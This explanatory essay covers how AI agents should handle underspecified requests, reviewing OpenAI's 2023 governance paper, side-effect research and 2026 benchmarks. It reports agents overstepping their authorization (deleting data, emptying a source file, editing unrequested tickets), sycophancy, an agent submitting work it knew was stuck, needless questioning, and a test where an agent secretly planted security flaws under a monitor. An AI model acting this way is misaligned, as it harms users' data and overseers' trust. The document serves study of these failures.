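# Setting safe default behaviors for AI agents when the user's intent is unclear

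## What does OpenAI's 2023 paper ask an agent to do when the user's wishes are unclear?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending emails, with little supervision. People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. Suppose a user with a full inbox types "clean up my old promotional emails". The user hasn't said whether to delete the emails or archive them, or whether "old" means a month or five years. It is also unclear which senders count, since a shop that sends weekly offers may also send receipts. A request is underspecified when it omits something the agent needs to know to do what the user wants. A human assistant would guess at some of the missing details and ask about the rest. An agent's default behavior is what it does in such cases unless told otherwise.

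In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed how developers should set these defaults. Their paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, describes seven practices for keeping agents safe and for deciding who is responsible when one causes harm. Setting default behaviors is one of the seven, and section 4.3 covers it in two dense paragraphs and three open questions.

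### Who sets the defaults, and why it matters

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility for an agent among three parties. The model developer trains the AI model. The system deployer builds the model into a product and runs it for users, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the model to tools and designing the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. In the inbox example, the deployer might be a small firm that sells an email assistant built on another company's model. One company can also hold several roles. The paper's example is a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, where OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with the maker of the app.

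Dividing responsibility among the developer, deployer and user matters because several parties can often prevent the same accident. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required explicit approval before the agent acted, and the user could have declined to let it buy things at all. The airline could also have required a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, the paper proposes that society agree beforehand on what a prudent party in each role does, so that people can see who fell short after an accident.

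In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk that OpenAI posted in April 2024, the paper's first author, Shavit, said that regulation or insurance might one day depend on whether developers build in the expected defaults. He warned that people should therefore not expand the set of expected defaults too far.

The other six practices are testing whether an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, showing the user what it is doing, having a second AI system monitor it, making it traceable to a responsible person, and making sure someone can shut it down. Shavit and colleagues see the seven practices as layers of defense and concede that even all of them together would not remove the risk. They report no experiments and support their case for defaults with argument and invented examples like the cheesecake.

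### Defaults, approvals and refusals

A user's explicit instruction overrides a default. If an email agent archives emails by default and the user writes "delete them for good", the agent deletes them.

A deployer can also require the agent to stop before a high-stakes action and wait for the user's approval, even if the agent is sure what the user wants. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction. In the inbox example, the user could see a confirmation screen before the agent permanently erases 4,000 messages.

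An agent should refuse some actions even when the user's instruction is clear and specific, such as breaking into a colleague's account and emptying it. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" says that users should "often" be able to overrule defaults, and that agents may need to refuse harm that the user intends. It also discusses blocking some actions outright, such as controlling weapons. The developer can build such a block into the model, the deployer can build it into the surrounding software, and users can set limits of their own.

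Defaults are useful because user approvals and software blocks both have weaknesses. A user who must approve many decisions has to approve each one quickly, so approval becomes what the authors call a "rubber stamp". An agent blocked from taking an action might still send an email that persuades a person to take it, particularly if nobody trained the model to respect the restriction. Defaults shape the agent's own choices, including the hundreds of small ones that no user would want to confirm.

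The paper's section on legibility also includes a useful rule that actions the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In the inbox example, the agent could archive messages without asking and show a list of what it moved, since the user can move any message back. It would need the user's approval before permanently deleting messages.

### How the proposal works, step by step

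The agent may begin by asking users for their goals and preferences. Shavit and colleagues expect the answers to almost always be unclear or incomplete, because users "don't want to have to tell their life story" to get help with a cake. Similarly, few people could list every email sender they care about, and even fewer would take the time to do it.

The paper asks the agent to fall back on common-sense background preferences for whatever the user leaves out. Its one example is that users prefer an agent not to spend their money. This cannot be a ban on spending, because elsewhere in the paper an agent helps a user bake a chocolate cake by finding vendors and having the ingredients delivered, which costs money. A sensible reading is that the agent should spend no more than the task plainly calls for, which would permit buying flour but not a plane ticket. The paper does not list other preferences,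 but an email agent would need similar ones, for instance that people want to keep receipts or that they do not want an assistant to write to strangers on their behalf.

When the agent knows nothing about this particular user, OpenAI suggests, as a more general heuristic, that it err toward the least disruptive actions that still achieve the goal. OpenAI cites a technical paper for this, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). Side effects are changes an agent causes that are not part of what the user asked for. To avoid them, Krakovna and colleagues give an agent extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable.

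The heuristic requires the agent to achieve the user's goal as well as limit disruption. Doing nothing would disrupt the inbox least, but it would not clean anything up. Archiving seems the right choice if the user wants a clear inbox, because the user can undo it. If the real problem is that the mailbox has run out of storage, though, archiving may free no space, and deletion becomes the least disruptive action that works. Unsubscribing from every list might serve the user better than either, but it would change what arrives next month, which the user did not mention. The heuristic narrows the agent's options, but the agent needs some idea of the goal before it can rank them by how disruptive they are, and the goal is what is unclear.

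To address this remaining uncertainty, Shavit and colleagues advise developers and deployers to build in features that make an agent aware of its uncertainty about the user's goals, so that it isn't overconfident about what the user wants (section 4.3, second paragraph). They cite Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which he argues for machines that start out unsure of human preferences and learn them from what people do.

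Developers can train agents, or deployers can prompt them, to request clarification when the user's wishes are unclear, "especially when it may change their actions". "Should I archive these or delete them?" meets this condition because the two answers lead to different actions. "Do you enjoy any of these newsletters?" meets it only if the agent would spare the ones the user enjoys. If the agent would archive everything older than a year regardless of the answer, the question wastes the user's time.

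This advice draws on two works about inferring a person's intent. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modeled help as a game in which a human and a robot share one payoff but only the human knows what produces it, so the robot gains by finding out. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed the idea in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), under the name "assistance games".

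Shavit and colleagues see drawbacks to asking users questions, but in an earlier section they count well-timed questions among the benefits of agents, because answering one in plain language may be easier than finding the right setting in an app with a complicated menu.

### Pandering, and the cost of questions

An agent that understands its user well may still serve the user badly. Shavit and colleagues warn that some AI systems are sycophantic, meaning they produce what they think the user believes instead of what is true. For example, a user might remark that everything in the inbox from a certain shop is junk. A sycophantic agent would agree and remove all of it, including the warranty for the user's new refrigerator.

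The warning cites *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Sharma's team found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found that, in the human ratings companies use to train assistants, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

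The OpenAI authors guessed that pandering "may reflect a deficiency of current techniques" for aligning AI systems with their users' true goals. Later work mostly supports this guess but suggests the cause is more complicated. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available model versions from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before the later stages, in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant, but was present in every version that had been through them.

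It is less clear that human raters are to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers raters preferred with those they rejected in three large datasets. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

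Their other main result is more directly relevant to defaults. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited agreement. When the profile matched the user, the models agreed in cases where they should have corrected or qualified the user's claim about 7 percentage points more often on average. This rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference.

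Those users were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found something similar with 38 real people who used a chatbot for two weeks. When models gave personal advice, having a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. When explaining political topics, the two models tested mirrored the user's views more closely only if they could infer those views correctly.

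This complicates the 2023 proposal, because knowing more about a user helps an agent fill gaps but can also make it more inclined to tell the user what they want to hear. It is uncertain how much this affects an agent's actions, since all of these experiments scored written answers and none gave a model control of a mailbox. The size of the effect varied between models, which suggests that developers can keep it small.

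The paper also warns about asking too often. Frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use and can intrude on privacy when the answers are sensitive. An agent that asked about each sender in the inbox would soon take longer than the user would alone. It might also ask whether to keep messages from a fertility clinic or a debt adviser, and so collect facts that the user never meant to discuss with it.

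### What the paper leaves open

Shavit and colleagues end section 4.3 with three questions:

- What other default behaviors could model developers and system deployers instill in agents to reduce errors and harms?
- How should these default behaviors be balanced when they conflict?
- How is responsibility for instilling certain behaviors divided between the model developer, who may not have intended the model for a particular agent, and the system deployer?

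OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems*, a call for proposals that opened on December 14, 2023, offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $100,000 to work on such problems. It reduced the topic to a single question about which default behaviors and assumptions would make agents safer. This summary omitted the division of responsibility and conflicts between defaults.

Shavit said in his talk that the model developer is mainly responsible for setting defaults, but that the deployer can set them too because it writes the prompts. This still leaves hard cases. For example, a developer may train a model to prefer archiving emails to deleting them, and the maker of an email assistant may then instruct it to keep mailboxes as small as possible. If the agent deletes a receipt, both companies contributed to the deletion. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that a developer cannot guarantee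 to deployers how a model will behave, so a deployer cannot rely on the model to follow a default. OpenAI has since described how it intends its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, first published in 2024.

The first paragraph of section 4.3 tells developers to have agents fill in the gaps, while the second tells them to have agents ask, and ends by warning against asking too often. These instructions are in tension, but how much an agent should infer and how much it should ask is not on the list, and the authors give no threshold. One could treat this as a case of conflicting defaults, since an agent might either guess sensibly or check with the user unprompted, but the authors do not make that connection. An email agent faced with 300 old messages from a pharmacy, some of them advertisements and some perhaps prescription records, could follow their advice equally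 well by quietly archiving them all or by stopping to ask.

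## How can an agent tell which side effects to avoid?

To choose the least disruptive action, an agent has to know which changes would bother the user. Researchers studied this problem before language-model agents became common, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some results and learns to maximize its total reward.

Suppose a designer gives an email agent one point for every old promotional message it removes. The score doesn't account for receipts, so the agent loses no points for deleting them. If deleting a whole folder of receipts lets it remove one more advertisement, the agent will delete the folder to gain the point. Leaving receipts out of the reward has the same effect as giving them a value of zero, even though the designer never intended that.

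The designer could add penalties for deleting receipts, contracts and travel bookings, but the list would never be complete. Adding a penalty after each accident wouldn't prevent new kinds of accident. Krakovna and colleagues compare this difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed in 1969. The frame problem is that a full description of an action must also specify everything the action leaves unchanged.

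A simpler idea is to reward the agent for staying able to return to its starting state, which discourages irreversible actions. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action. For example, a robot making an omelette loses the reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward no longer discourages further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

### Keeping later tasks possible

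Krakovna and colleagues started from the observation that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. A broken vase is a loss partly because nobody can put flowers in it. Their agent therefore receives the reward for its current task plus an extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable:

extra reward in state s = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

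- s is the state of the world, such as which emails exist and where they are.
- Vᵢ(s) measures how achievable later task i is from that state. It is 1 if the task's goal already holds and 0 if the task has become impossible. Otherwise it shrinks by a factor γ, a number below 1, for every step the agent would need.
- F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. The researchers treated every possible goal state as equally likely.
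- D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because they interpret γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step.
- β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. They chose the highest value at which the agent still completed its current task.

In a hypothetical example, an agent can either archive or delete the old messages in an inbox. Archiving earns a reward of 1.0 for the current task, while deleting earns 1.1 because it also frees some storage. Four later tasks are equally likely, and one of them, claiming a refrigerator repair, needs an old warranty email. For simplicity, each later task counts as 1 if it is possible and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how many steps it takes. All four tasks remain possible after archiving, but only three do after deletion, so the expected share of achievable tasks falls from 1 to 0.75.

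The totals are 1.0 + β for archiving and 1.1 + 0.75β for deleting. Archiving has the higher total when β exceeds 0.4, so the agent deletes the messages when β is 0.2 (1.25 against 1.20) and archives them when β is 1 (2.00 against 1.85).

The agent reaches this result without anyone telling it that warranties matter, but the result depends heavily on the choice of later tasks. If only one of 100 equally likely tasks needed the old email, deletion would lower the share to 0.99, and the agent would archive nothing unless β exceeded 10.

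Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the first, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the second, taking the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently. In two harder puzzles, boxes block the way to coins that disappear when the agent collects them, so the agent cannot finish without irreversible actions. The table shows the average number of side effects per attempt after training.

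| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For later tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| For later tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method avoided every side effect in the three worlds where it could run. The estimate was less reliable but still worked much better than giving no extra reward. These worlds are tiny, yet the exact calculation ran out of memory with only three boxes.

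### When the agent interferes with other people

An agent that wants to keep later tasks possible has a reason to stop other people from making them impossible, which Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive. They demonstrated it in a gridworld modeled on a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer who will eat it. The agent went out of its way to take the dish off the belt, because no later task could involve the sushi once the customer had eaten it. Similarly, an email agent might hide old drafts from a colleague who is deleting them from a shared mailbox.

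Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed a default course of action, such as doing nothing, since the start. A later task counts only if both the agent and the copy could complete it, and the slower of the two determines its value. The sushi is gone in the copy's world, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The exact version of the agent stopped interfering entirely, and the estimated version went from 0.64 to 0.05 interferences per attempt. The researchers also proved that in a world without chance events, no behavior earns more of the extra reward than the default.

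Comparing an agent's effects with a default outcome requires somebody to choose the default, and it is often unclear what "doing nothing" means for an agent that is already running. The comparison also gives the agent no incentive to prevent a loss that would happen by default. If a mail provider is about to erase a folder of family photos, the agent would let it happen unless its task included saving them.

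Chance events make the comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and not break the vase in the other 90%. To do so, it must know whether the person would have knocked over the vase this time, and the researchers don't know how to give it that information outside a simulation.

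Comparing with a default from the start can also lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have fallen by default. One remedy is to restart the comparison at every step, but then the agent can ignore delayed damage. If it leaves a door open and the wind later breaks a vase indoors, the breakage counts as part of the new default. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare from the start and to reward the agent for the vase being safe instead of for lifting it.

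### Two other approaches

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a closely related method. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one. Before acting, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action with how well it could do so after doing nothing. The method penalizes the total difference, counting gains as well as losses. It would therefore penalize an email agent for giving itself access to the user's bank account, whereas the future-tasks method with a default penalizes only lost options. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method produced cautious and effective behavior even with randomly generated auxiliary goals.

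An agent could also ask its user which side effects to avoid. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a robot that must turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, boxes and doors. The robot plans to change only the features that its user has explicitly permitted it to change, but it may ask about others. It chooses its question by minimax regret. For each possible question, it works out how far it could still fall short of the best plan its user would permit, then asks the question for which this worst case is smallest.

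The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows one safe plan and is looking for a better one. The same team's 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers a robot that doesn't yet know a safe plan because every route to the switch disturbs something. The robot can ask questions, such as whether it may move a certain box, and it tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

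This approach follows the user's actual wishes, but it requires a list of everything that could change. Krakovna and colleagues object that making this list adds to the designer's work. *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, a University of Cambridge discussion outline, adds that the amount of human feedback needed may become impractical as the problem grows. For example, an inbox with 4,000 messages has at least 4,000 features that an agent could change.

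All three methods come from settings where researchers could describe the whole world to the agent, which nobody can do for a person's email, calendar and files. Researchers have nevertheless applied versions of the penalties to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) kept the form of Turner's penalty but replaced its calculations with scores from weaker models, which compared a coding agent's proposed changes with a cautious alternative. In the coding test, the agent had secret instructions to plant security flaws, so the results provide little evidence about accidental side effects.

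### How often current agents overstep

Several teams measured side effects in language-model agents in 2026. *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced SABench, 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets (records of problems for a company's staff to resolve). Each task contains a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two of her emails have that subject. In another, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and the agent can also see a linked internal ticket. Four of the 11 models tested added an unrequested comment to the ticket.

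Each model attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total, and was told to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. The models took actions the request did not authorize in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on the 45 ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the rest. Among the models, the overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks.

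According to the abstract, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an out-of-scope action. Ambiguous tasks inflate this figure because they have no goal to check and the scoring program automatically marks their goals as met. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

Coding agents can do more damage because they can run commands on a computer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 scenarios with harmless requests. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of passwords. The team tested four coding products with six models, in about 7,500 runs.

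The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, so asking had no obvious downside, although its rates exclude a few runs that timed out.

Telling the agent its limits may help, but it is uncertain how much. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. Removing the paragraph raised the rate at which the agent overstepped its limits from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Across the full set of 500 scenarios, which also differed in other ways, the gap between the most and least explicit requests was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

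In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vague requests about the servers and software that a company runs on. Their UnderSpecBench has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. Each has 32 wordings that differ in how clearly the user states the action and its target, and in how much a mistake would matter. The team tested five combinations of agent and model with confirmation prompts turned off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where the agent stopped or asked, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

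Vague targets caused most of the errors. When the request named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%). An agent following the 2023 proposal should become more careful as the possible damage grows. However, Ji's team changed only the wording of the request, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found no greater danger.

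These five combinations used older or smaller models, but newer ones still cause side effects. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave 150 coding tasks to four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm the researchers were checking for. In one task, the user wanted a script that could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice, and an agent achieved this by emptying the user's source file. The researchers had selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these rates are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in ordinary work.

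### Who decides what the user authorized?

All of these rates depend on someone's judgment of what the user authorized. SABench lists the permitted changes for each task and also allows an agent to mark a message as read after handling it. A program flags every other change. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six, they approved a change that the program had flagged, so SABench seems somewhat too strict. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28, which suggests that many requests have no single correct boundary.

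SABench is strictest on ambiguous tasks, where any change an agent makes before asking a question counts as a violation. That includes saving a draft or archiving a message, even though the 2023 paper's advice would often favor such reversible actions. This strictness doesn't explain most of the result. If we count only changes that people outside the workspace could see, the models still overstepped on 27.3% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 2.0% of the others.

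OverEager-Bench specifies in advance which actions are out of scope in each scenario, and a program flags runs that include them. When two people rechecked 50 runs, they rejected 6 of the program's 25 flags and found no violations it had missed. All six errors came from one of the 24 scenario types, where a faulty check could flag an agent without good reason. The true rates of out-of-scope actions are therefore probably somewhat lower than reported, but the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands is too large for these errors to explain.

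UnderSpecBench is a fairer test of whether agents guess than of how well they guess. Each task has one correct target, even when the user writes only "the old one" and several objects fit, so a sensible guess will often be marked wrong. With the vaguest targets, agents went ahead in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs, depending on the combination tested. Ji and colleagues had disabled the confirmation step that might have caught the agents' mistakes.

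Caution also has drawbacks. On 115 of the SABench tasks, the researchers told three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Out-of-scope actions fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of that drop occurs because the test ends when the agent asks a question, so the user can't answer and let it finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rate of out-of-scope actions in the main test, also asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of its runs on unambiguous tasks.

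## When should an agent ask the user instead of guessing?

Shavit and colleagues based their advice about clarifying questions on research into assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formal definition from 2016, the reward depends on θ, which describes what the person wants. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. In the inbox example, θ would represent whether the user wants the old promotional emails deleted or kept.

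When a person and a machine share the same reward, the person has a reason to teach the machine. Hadfield-Menell's team imagine a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. The robot could take this as a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of 47.84 points. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. A machine may therefore misread people if it assumes they act as they would alone.

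The machine can provably play optimally by tracking only the state of the world and its current probabilities for θ. Finding the best strategy is still hard when there are many possible goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own test environment has roughly 10^400. The 2016 definition also assumes that the person's wishes stay fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets those wishes change from round to round.

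Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an agent playing an assistance game can wait to ask a question until the answer matters. In one of their simulated kitchens, a robot fetches an apple that may turn out to have worms in it, and it doesn't know whether the person would want a wormy apple in the trash or the compost. A system that learns all of the person's preferences before it starts work has to ask about this in advance. The assistance-game agent asks only if it finds worms. Similarly, an email agent could search for old promotional messages first and ask about deleting them only if it found some.

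### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns the answer before acting:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × (best expected score after that answer) − (best expected score without asking)

Suppose the email agent estimates an 80% chance that the user wants the old messages deleted and a 20% chance that the user wants to keep them. Deleting scores 10 if the user wanted that and −100 if not. Archiving scores 8 if the user wanted deletion, since the messages still take up space, and 10 if the user wanted to keep them.

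- Deleting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12
- Archiving: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4

If the agent doesn't ask, it should archive, which has an expected score of 8.4, even though the user probably wants deletion. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can score 10 whichever option the user wants. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, and the agent should ask only if interrupting the user lowers the score by less than that.

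The question is worth so little because archiving is reversible. Suppose the agent could only delete the messages or leave them alone, and leaving them alone scored 0 if the user wanted them deleted and 10 if not. The agent's best option without asking would then score 2, and the question would be worth 8. The question would also be worth 8 if the mailbox were full and archiving freed no space, because archiving would then be no better than leaving the messages alone.

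In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described how a program can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. His program, LookOut, read a person's incoming email and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule a meeting. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it acted, and in between it asked. Horvitz derived the thresholds by weighing the benefit of acting correctly against the harm of acting wrongly or interrupting.

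In the email example, suppose asking a question subtracts 2 points from the agent's score. An agent that can only delete or do nothing should do nothing if the probability that the user wants deletion is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 98%, and delete if it is higher. An agent that can also archive should never ask, because the answer would gain it at most 1.96 points on average. If asking subtracts only 1 point, the agent that can archive should ask when the probability is between 50% and 99%.

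A real agent doesn't know these numbers. The 0.8 is a guess about a particular person, and the −100 depends on what the messages contain. How disruptive a question is depends on whether the user is at the keyboard or asleep. The agent may also have missed a possibility, for instance that the user mainly wanted to unsubscribe. Suri, Mathur and colleagues simplify the problem in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* by considering only the settings a software tool needs, such as a date or a folder, and the values each can take. They also separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions.

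The calculation is also sensitive to misunderstandings. If the user misspeaks or the agent misreads the reply 5% of the time, the value of the question falls from 1.6 to 0.42. Most of the loss comes from the 1% of cases in which the agent deletes messages the user wanted to keep.

### What agents gain from asking

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps current agents. They took tasks that models could at least partly complete and removed information from the instructions, such as which file to use, to create 285 underspecified versions. In some of these, agents could still work out what was missing. Each model tried every version three times, with and without a tool for asking questions. A second language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing information.

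One hundred of these versions involved connecting to outside software, and Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of the original tasks. With information missing, it solved 47%, which rose to 78% when it could ask questions. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2 from 42% to 74% and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 65%. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. None of the models fully recovered, and poor questions may be part of the reason. An AI judge often criticized the models for combining several questions into one. The judge also found that GPT-5.2 misinterpreted the reply in 30% of the runs where it asked a question.

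The models differed greatly in how often they asked. In the same set of tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu's team also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user to make questions seem more or less burdensome. The table shows the results over 300 runs. The gain is the increase in the average share of intermediate goals the agent reached, compared with when it could not ask.

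| What the model knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 points |

The first 124 questions brought most of the benefit, and going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems somewhat able to identify which questions matter most. A sentence about the user's availability is enough to change how often it asks. These figures can't show which setting is best, because Pu and colleagues didn't measure how much an interruption burdens a real person.

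The wording of a request also affects whether an agent notices that something is missing. Pu's team found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong guess, while removing the phrase could make the gap more obvious. In tests by Ji and colleagues, vague descriptions of the target were the main reason agents changed the wrong thing.

### Agents that ask too little

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks that people modified so that each had three to five gaps, most of which the agent can't see at the start. Some gaps were missing details, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick", and some were contradictions between instructions. The agent could ask a simulated human, which gave useful answers only to questions about a gap. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at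 least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

These drops overstate how poorly the agents ask questions, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of the gaps in database tasks. At that rate, an agent would resolve all four gaps in a task only about 15% of the time if the gaps were independent. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro resolved only 23% of the gaps in database tasks and 31% in software tasks, and no model resolved half of the gaps in software tasks.

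An agent often has to begin work before it can tell what to ask, so asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve this. When Elfeki's team gave Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 63% to 11%. An agent that has to begin work before asking has reason to start with steps that are easy to reverse.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave a separate agent the job of spotting missing information. Their system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of underspecified coding tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They built the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI stopped recommending in February 2026. Elfeki and colleagues avoided this set because leading models have memorized many of its problems. A model that has memorized a solution can fill a gap without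 asking, so the exact percentages may not carry over to new work. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. Its newer method first looks broadly for possible questions and then selects among them. With all four models tested, it was better at balancing the need to ask necessary questions against the need to avoid unnecessary ones.

A model can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they were simply given the questions, no model asked for clarification more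 than about 5% of the time.

The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the models also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous. The models were also prompted to answer directly, and a wrong answer about a film does little harm. But Elfeki's team saw similar behavior in agents. In 45% of what they classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

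### Agents that ask too much

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models can tell when a question is unnecessary. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one member's preference between two options is unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the answer, the agent should ask. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, learning more about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose relaxing a requirement.

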